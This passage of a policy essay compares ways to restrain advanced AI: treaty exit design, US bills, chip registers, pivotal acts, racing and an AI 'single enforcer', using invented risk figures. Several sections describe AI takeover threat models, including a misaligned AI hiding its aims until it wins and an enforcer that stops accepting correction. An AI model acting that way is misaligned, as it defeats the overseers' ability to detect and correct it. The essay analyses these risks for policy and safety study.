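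Judicial review makes a safety measure somewhat less protective. A judge may find too little evidence for a disaster that hasn't happened, and a hearing may reveal how to make the model do something dangerous. Closed hearings and orders that stay in force during an appeal would reduce both risks, but they would also make it easier for a Secretary to punish a company in secret. Courts can help only people who know what officials have done to them, and Americans learned about the bulk collection of their phone records from the press. A ban on publishing AI research should therefore exempt reports about how officials enforce it, which would weaken the ban very little. These safeguards would be hard to extend to a worldwide regime, because a Chinese dissident can't appeal to an American judge.

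### Why an easy exit breeds distrust

An easy exit also creates a commitment problem between rival states. If one side can leave quickly, the other has to worry that it will, and may leave first.

Suppose two countries have halted AI development, and each must decide whether to stay in the agreement without knowing what the other will do. These are one country's payoffs, in invented units, and the other's are the same:

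| This country's choice | The other stays | The other leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Quick exit: stay | 6 | 0 |
| Quick exit: leave | 5 | 3 |
| Slow exit: stay | 6 | 2 |
| Slow exit: leave | 4 | 3 |

Both countries do best if both stay in the agreement. With a quick exit, however, a country that stays while the other leaves gets nothing, because its rival has a head start. A country should therefore stay only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the other will. With a slow exit, such as a long notice period with inspectors still in place, the country left behind has time to respond, so a country needs to be only about 33 per cent sure to stay. If a spy scandal cut each side's confidence to 60 per cent, the quick-exit agreement would collapse even though neither side wanted it to, while the slow-exit agreement would survive.

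A country gains less by leaving the agreement if exit is slow, if chips are stored under joint guard, or if either side may immediately match any training the other resumes. Ending the agreement for everyone can be fairly easy because it gives neither side a head start, but withdrawal by one country should be slow.

Notice periods need careful wording. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it withdrew in 2003, it said it had only one day of notice left to give. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

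Other designs only move the problem. With an expiry date, both sides spend the months before the deadline preparing for the race that may follow, and they have less to lose from cheating. With exit conditions, the parties have to choose who judges whether the conditions are met. Sanctions need someone to impose them, and no one can easily impose them on the United States or China. If an AI enforces the measure, the problem is whose orders it really follows.

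A slow exit can also do harm. If the other members used the inspectorate for repression, a decent government would want to leave at once. The drafters could let any member expel inspectors from private homes immediately but require long notice before it resumed large training runs. That would weaken checks on small clusters, but a country that left would get most of its head start from large ones.

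### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Amodei's November 2026 plan outlines American legislation that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training.

Each wait would end automatically, which makes it one of the most reversible restrictions proposed. If a company now takes six months to produce a much stronger model, adding the wait would slow it by a quarter to a third. If AI cut the six months to one, the same wait would slow it by two thirds to three quarters. The rule would therefore slow companies most when progress is fastest. Foreign companies wouldn't have to wait, however. If the American lead is six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate,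 two or three waits could use it up. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Three bills in Congress would write comparable powers into law. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe them, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

- **FRONTIER**, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised since July, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
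- **MONITOR**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. This reverses the usual staged start by putting the strongest power first. That order makes sense if an emergency is likely within 18 months, but officials would use the power before they had much practice with the rest of the system. The sponsors promise due process and describe the emergency authority as "targeted" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,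 2026).

A more ambitious idea is for several countries to build advanced AI in one joint project. In 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought proposed modelling it on Intelsat, an international body founded in 1964 that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States began with 61 per cent of the votes, but the founding agreements were explicitly temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's share at 40 per cent. The United States therefore gave up its majority on a schedule it had accepted at the start. But a superintelligence, unlike satellites, might let its owner ignore the other members.

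| Proposal | Who could end it, and how |
|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Each wait ends by itself; the regulator can lift a block on training; Congress can repeal the law |
| FRONTIER (emergency power in the July version) | The Secretary can withdraw an order; a hearing or a court can overturn it; Congress can repeal the law |
| MONITOR | The regulator can approve a model; Congress can repeal the licensing system |
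| SAFE AI | The regulator can loosen its limits; Congress can repeal the law, but stricter state laws would remain |
| Draft treaty on AI chips | The United States and China, only if they agree |
| Joint project like Intelsat | The members, by weighted vote or when they renegotiate a temporary agreement |

Repeal is harder than the table suggests. A president who liked the new powers could veto the repeal, and would then need only a little over a third of one chamber to keep them. Congress is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes as surprisingly fast, but by early December Congress had passed none of the three bills.

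A member that left a joint project would want to take something with it. If every member kept a copy of the AI, anyone could leave, but each departure would create another independent owner of a dangerous system. If no member could run the AI without the others, leaving would be safe for everyone else but nearly pointless for the member that left. Such a project would be hard to abuse while its members disagreed, but if they all agreed to abuse it, no outside project could stop them.

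### Do such rules protect the leading companies?

Critics charge that safety rules entrench the leading companies. A large developer can pay for auditors and lawyers and wait three months more easily than a start-up can, and once it has spent money to comply, it has a reason to oppose repeal. Critics are most suspicious when the leading company writes the rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

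Supporters of regulation reply that the rules can depend on size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act's duties vary with the size of the developer, and a sponsor says the act concentrates on a "handful of companies". This answers the complaint for small start-ups but not for a company just below the threshold, whose costs would jump as it caught up.

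A limit on growth, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, could preserve a leader's advantage, while a common ceiling would erode it. Suppose a leader trains with 100 units of compute and a challenger with 20. If the regulator lets each double its compute every year, after three years they will have 800 and 160, and the leader will still have five times as much. If it instead caps everyone at 200 units, a challenger that doubles its compute every year will draw level in a little over three years. Amodei's wait could also help challengers, if only companies with a much stronger model had to observe it.

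Leading companies may also want rules that are too weak. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the bill put the company's business interests first and would arguably have made it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. Passing a weak law might also leave Congress less willing to act again. Both complaints are about companies shaping the rules, but one is an argument for less regulation and the other for more, so the motives of a bill's backers are a poor guide to whether it goes too far.

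### Keeping the option without using it

Governments unsure whether they will need to restrain AI could prepare to do so without restraining anyone yet. Barnett's recommendations, which include tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated, are preparations of this kind. For example, a register of large chip clusters would make a later halt easier to enforce, while leaving the clusters' owners free to train any model in the meantime.

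Barnett adds that monitoring like this is less useful to governments that would accept much less certainty about what others are doing. A country that planned to rely on lawsuits against careless developers wouldn't need to know where every chip was.

The main objection is that building the machinery makes its use more likely. Once a register exists, a minister who wants to restrict AI for a bad reason can do so in weeks instead of years, and Bostrom's phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" applies to small systems as well as large ones. The objection is sound but not decisive, because the machinery also makes good uses more likely. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will prove so dangerous that only a halt can prevent a catastrophe, and that starting to track chips now would raise the chance of a successful halt from 40 to 70 per cent. Tracking would then prevent a catastrophe in 6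 per cent of possible futures, so it would do more harm than good only if it led to an equally bad and lasting abuse in more than 6 per cent of them. That seems unlikely for a bare register, but much less unlikely for chips that someone can switch off remotely.

Governments may also act without a prepared procedure, and act worse. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues for a federal law partly because officials who had no such procedure responded to a new AI model with improvised export controls and without due process. A procedure can limit officials as well as give them powers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have limited them by making its emergency orders the only legal way to act.

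Legislators can make a register of chips harder to misuse by letting it record where chips are but not what they compute, giving it to an agency with no power to restrict chips, and requiring a new law before anyone else may use it for enforcement. These limits would somewhat slow the response to an emergency. A later parliament could remove them, but only by a public vote. A register is also easy to end, because companies replace their chips every few years and the list would soon be obsolete if the agency stopped updating it. A government that then changed its mind would have to find the newer chips without an up-to-date register.

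## The proposals compared on the same numbers

A register of chips is easy to end because it stops no one from doing anything. The five stronger proposals would all prevent some activity, and each depends on a different thing going right. In this table, "state force" means sabotage or air strikes.

| Proposal | What it bets on | How fast it fails | Would anyone notice? | Who could undo the failure? | What a half-success looks like |
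|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute regime | Rival states keep an agreement for decades | Over years, or in weeks if the treaty collapses | Usually, but perhaps not a hidden project | Member governments, if they agree | Several years of delay, then a jump in capability |
| Pivotal act | One developer's AI is aligned, and its owners give up power afterwards | In hours or days | Yes, but probably too late | Only the developer, if it still controls its AI | Rivals with fewer chips, a grievance and a reason to hide |
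| State force | A rival gives up or falls behind without a major war | In hours if war follows, in a year or two if the rival rebuilds | War at once, secret rebuilding perhaps not | The rival can replace data centres, but no one can undo a nuclear war | A short delay and a worse chance of a treaty |
| Racing for dominance | The right country wins, with an aligned AI | Slowly until someone wins, then perhaps in days | A misaligned AI might hide its aims until it had won | Only the winner, if its AI is obedient | A small lead that tempts rivals to attack |
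| Single enforcer | Its goals are right at the start, or it goes on accepting correction | At once if it is misaligned, over centuries if its values become outdated | Perhaps never | No one, unless the AI allows it | Lasting peace under a flawed constitution |

Partial successes matter because few plans this large work completely. A treaty that holds for eight years instead of forty still gives researchers eight years. A pivotal act that destroys half the world's AI chips may leave everyone worse off than before, and an enforcer with a flawed constitution may be impossible to improve.

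### One formula, three proposals

Total risk is k, the chance that a measure causes a lasting disaster, plus the AI risk that the measure does not remove. The formula treats both kinds of disaster as equally bad. The values of e and k in this table are invented.

| Measure | Share of target risk removed (e) | Chance of a lasting disaster (k) | Total if the target risk is 10% | Total if the target risk is 50% |
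|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Compute regime | 70% | 3% | 5.9% | 17.6% |
| Pivotal act | 90% | 15% | 15.9% | 19.3% |
| Single enforcer | 95% | 10% | 10.5% | 12.3% |

At a target risk of 10 per cent, only the compute regime is better than doing nothing. At 50 per cent all three proposals are better, and the enforcer is best. On these inputs, the compute regime becomes better than doing nothing at a target risk of about 4 per cent, the enforcer at 10.5 per cent and the pivotal act at 16 per cent. The enforcer overtakes the compute regime at about 28 per cent.

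Much of the disagreement over drastic measures is therefore about the target risk, even when the argument seems to be about tyranny or inspections. Estimates of that risk range from zero to more than 95 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10 to 25 per cent for Amodei, 20 for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, 46 for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, more than 80 for Hendrycks and more than 95 for Yudkowsky. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives zero for Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher. These figures are hard to compare, because many experts give no time limit and some count permanent loss of control as well as extinction. For Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, one paper gives 10 to 20 per cent and the other gives about 50.

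Estimates from a more systematic survey also fall on both sides of the point at which the decision changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. With the invented inputs, a compute regime would raise a 2 per cent risk to 3.6 per cent but lower a 10 per cent risk to 5.9 per cent. The survey's figures don't quite fit the formula. They are too high because humanity could recover from many catastrophes of that size, but they may also be too low for a world in which no one acts, because some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

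In the table, an AI enforcer comes out best for people with the highest estimates. Yudkowsky's institute is among them, but it wants a treaty because it doesn't believe that anyone knows how to build an enforcer that would obey its constitution.

### If alignment is hard, so is building the enforcer

The table lists the target risk and the enforcer's chance of failure as separate numbers, but both depend heavily on how hard alignment is. If developers can't align a superintelligence, the target risk is high, and whoever builds the enforcer will have the same problem.

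If someone who puts the target risk at 50 per cent also puts the enforcer's k at 40 per cent instead of 10, the enforcer's total rises from 12.3 to 41.5 per cent, and it goes from the best of the three proposals to the worst. It falls behind the compute regime once k passes about 15 per cent.

A pivotal act also depends on a powerful AI, so leaving its k at 15 per cent would bias the comparison against the enforcer. That AI may be easier to align because its task is more limited, but the act could also start a war. To treat the proposals alike, we can suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the target risk is 10 per cent, the enforcer's k is 5 per cent and the pivotal act's is 15 per cent. If it is hard, the target risk is 90 per cent and k is 75 per cent for both proposals. The target risk still averages 50 per cent, the compute regime's k stays at 3 per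 cent, and no measure's effectiveness changes.

| Measure | Total if alignment is easy | Total if alignment is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Compute regime | 5.9% | 29.2% | 17.6% |
| Pivotal act | 15.9% | 77.3% | 46.6% |
| Single enforcer | 5.5% | 76.1% | 40.8% |

The enforcer is best when alignment is easy, but by less than half a percentage point, and it is far worse than the compute regime when alignment is hard. The pivotal act is worse than doing nothing when alignment is easy and only modestly better than doing nothing when it is hard.

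This comparison slightly overrates the compute regime. If alignment is hard, researchers may not solve it before the treaty collapses, so the regime would probably remove less than 70 per cent of the risk. But in the hard case, the enforcer would do better only if the regime removed less than about 16 per cent.

*The Economics of p(doom)* describes experts as divided between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The first group can trust an AI enforcer but has little need of one, while the second has more need of one but much less reason to trust it. The case for building an enforcer soon is therefore strongest for someone who fears other developers will be careless but is confident that a careful developer could succeed.

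That position is coherent, just as a surgeon may think an operation is safe when a skilled surgeon performs it and deadly when most others do. But the developer would need evidence that its own methods were much better than its rivals', and METR wasn't confident that even Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment.

### Stricter inspections are easier to abuse

The powers that make the compute regime effective also make it dangerous. Suppose stricter inspections would raise its effectiveness from 70 to 85 per cent. At a target risk of 10 per cent, they are worth adding only if they leave k below about 4.5 per cent. At a target risk of 50 per cent, that limit rises to almost 11 per cent. People who fear AI more should therefore tolerate a regime that is much easier to abuse, and officials who want wider powers have a reason to exaggerate the risk from AI.

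Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued about how such powers would work in practice. One imagined American immigration officers hunting for illegal data centres, with a bigger budget and joint training with Chinese police, and doubted they would keep mistaken raids rare. Another replied that officers could shut down a data centre and tell its staff to find other jobs, whereas immigration officers have to detain people to do their work. That is true of large sites, but it would be less reassuring once the limit on chips had fallen so low that officers were searching homes.

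A third reader quoted critics who regard AI as a normal technology. They argue that defending against superintelligence means concentrating power, which they say would worsen the dangers they fear more, such as the undermining of democracy. They would enter a low target risk and a high k, and so reject the compute regime for both reasons. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which favours a halt, rates the halt's risk of a bad lock-in as medium, the same as under light regulation.

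### What supporters would change

Supporters of racing would object to the comparison with doing nothing, because they think a hostile state may win and rule permanently if their own country holds back. Suppose the chance of this is 20 per cent if superintelligence doesn't cause a catastrophe, and racing would halve it. At a target risk of 10 per cent, racing reduces the total danger only if the haste adds less than 10 percentage points to that risk. At a target risk of 50 per cent, the limit is just under 6 points. Racing therefore looks best to people who think alignment is easy, and even then only if their own government wouldn't abuse its victory.

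Barnett and Scher think a national race would be worse than that. They rate the risks of losing control of AI, of war and of bad lock-in all as high under an American government project to gain control of AI worldwide. They rate the risk of losing control as equally high under light regulation, so in their view racing wouldn't reduce that risk and could only add other dangers. The ratings are the judgement of two people who already wanted a halt, but supporters of racing have yet to show how going faster would make alignment easier.

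Supporters of state force would point out that a strike needs to remove only a small share of the risk if the danger is great enough. If a strike has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, it must remove almost half of a 10 per cent target risk to be worthwhile, but only about a twentieth of a 50 per cent risk. Whether a delay of a year or two removes even that much depends on how people use the time. The raids on Iraq and Iran also made later work harder to inspect.

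### Will anyone adopt the treaty?

A better objection from supporters of a pivotal act is that the formula assumes every measure gets adopted. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" is a useful test because the project has estimated its chances. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to inspect each other's data centres, jointly raise a shared limit on AI capability, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the project puts the chance of this or something like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent.

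At a target risk of 50 per cent, the compute regime's total rises from 17.6 to 43.5 per cent if governments have a 20 per cent chance of adopting it and otherwise do nothing. If the chance is 10 per cent, the total is 46.8 per cent, almost the same as the pivotal act's average of 46.6. On these numbers, the difficulty of getting a treaty removes nearly all of the compute regime's advantage over a pivotal act.

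Allowing for the chance that the treaty never happens is the change with the best evidence behind it, since no government has yet limited how much training anyone may do. But the pivotal act might never happen either. A developer would need a suitable AI before its rivals had one, and would have to keep the plan secret. People could still try other options after a failed attempt at a treaty, including milder agreements, but they may not be able to after a failed pivotal act. The comparison should therefore include the chance that each plan never starts and what people could still do afterwards.

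Supporters of a compute regime would assign it a higher effectiveness. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 75 per cent if almost no one tries to prevent it and 7 per cent if strong international cooperation allows ten years of careful work, a cut of about nine tenths. But this figure compares very good cooperation with almost no effort, and it leaves out the chance that governments abuse the regime.

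Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, is less optimistic. He told Rodriguez that the plan would still leave roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, and that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people. His figures happen to be close to the compute regime's invented total of 17.6 per cent at a target risk of 50 per cent.

The evidence for a high value of e is stronger over one decade than over several. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive lead. Its author, who contributed some of the plan's text, warns that stopping progress in chips and training methods might require measures that seem authoritarian. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or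 two, before it needs such measures. If the agreement broke down, members would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that no one could restart the race with far more computing power. But companies would have published their research in the meantime, and no one could make it secret again.

The case for lowering k, the chance of a lasting disaster, is weaker, though supporters would want to lower it too. The Forecasting Research Institute found that if AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees about a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies become authoritarian by 2040. Voters or protesters might reverse such a change, and a treaty between rival states doesn't depend on every member being a democracy. Even so, a k of 3 per cent looks optimistic for a regime that lasts several decades, because the governments running the inspections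 at the end may be very different from the ones that signed the treaty.

### Waiting for a safer enforcer

Supporters of an AI enforcer could lower its k by waiting. Plan A would start with a compute regime and give AI the final say over a few dangerous powers only in about 2040, if researchers were then very certain that it was aligned. A president would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them in a coup.

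Suppose ten years of research cut the enforcer's k from 40 to 10 per cent. Suppose also that the compute regime had a 3 per cent chance of going permanently wrong and a 5 per cent chance of failing to prevent an AI catastrophe during those years. If the target risk was still 50 per cent afterwards, the total risk would be about 19 per cent, compared with 41.5 per cent for an enforcer built at once. Waiting would be worthwhile even if the research only cut k to about 30 per cent.

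The hard part would be knowing that k had fallen. Kokotajlo isn't sure even a decade would be enough to solve alignment, and Plan A lets the pause continue if it isn't. Because a misaligned AI could hide its aims, ten years of good test results could make people more confident in the enforcer without making it any safer.
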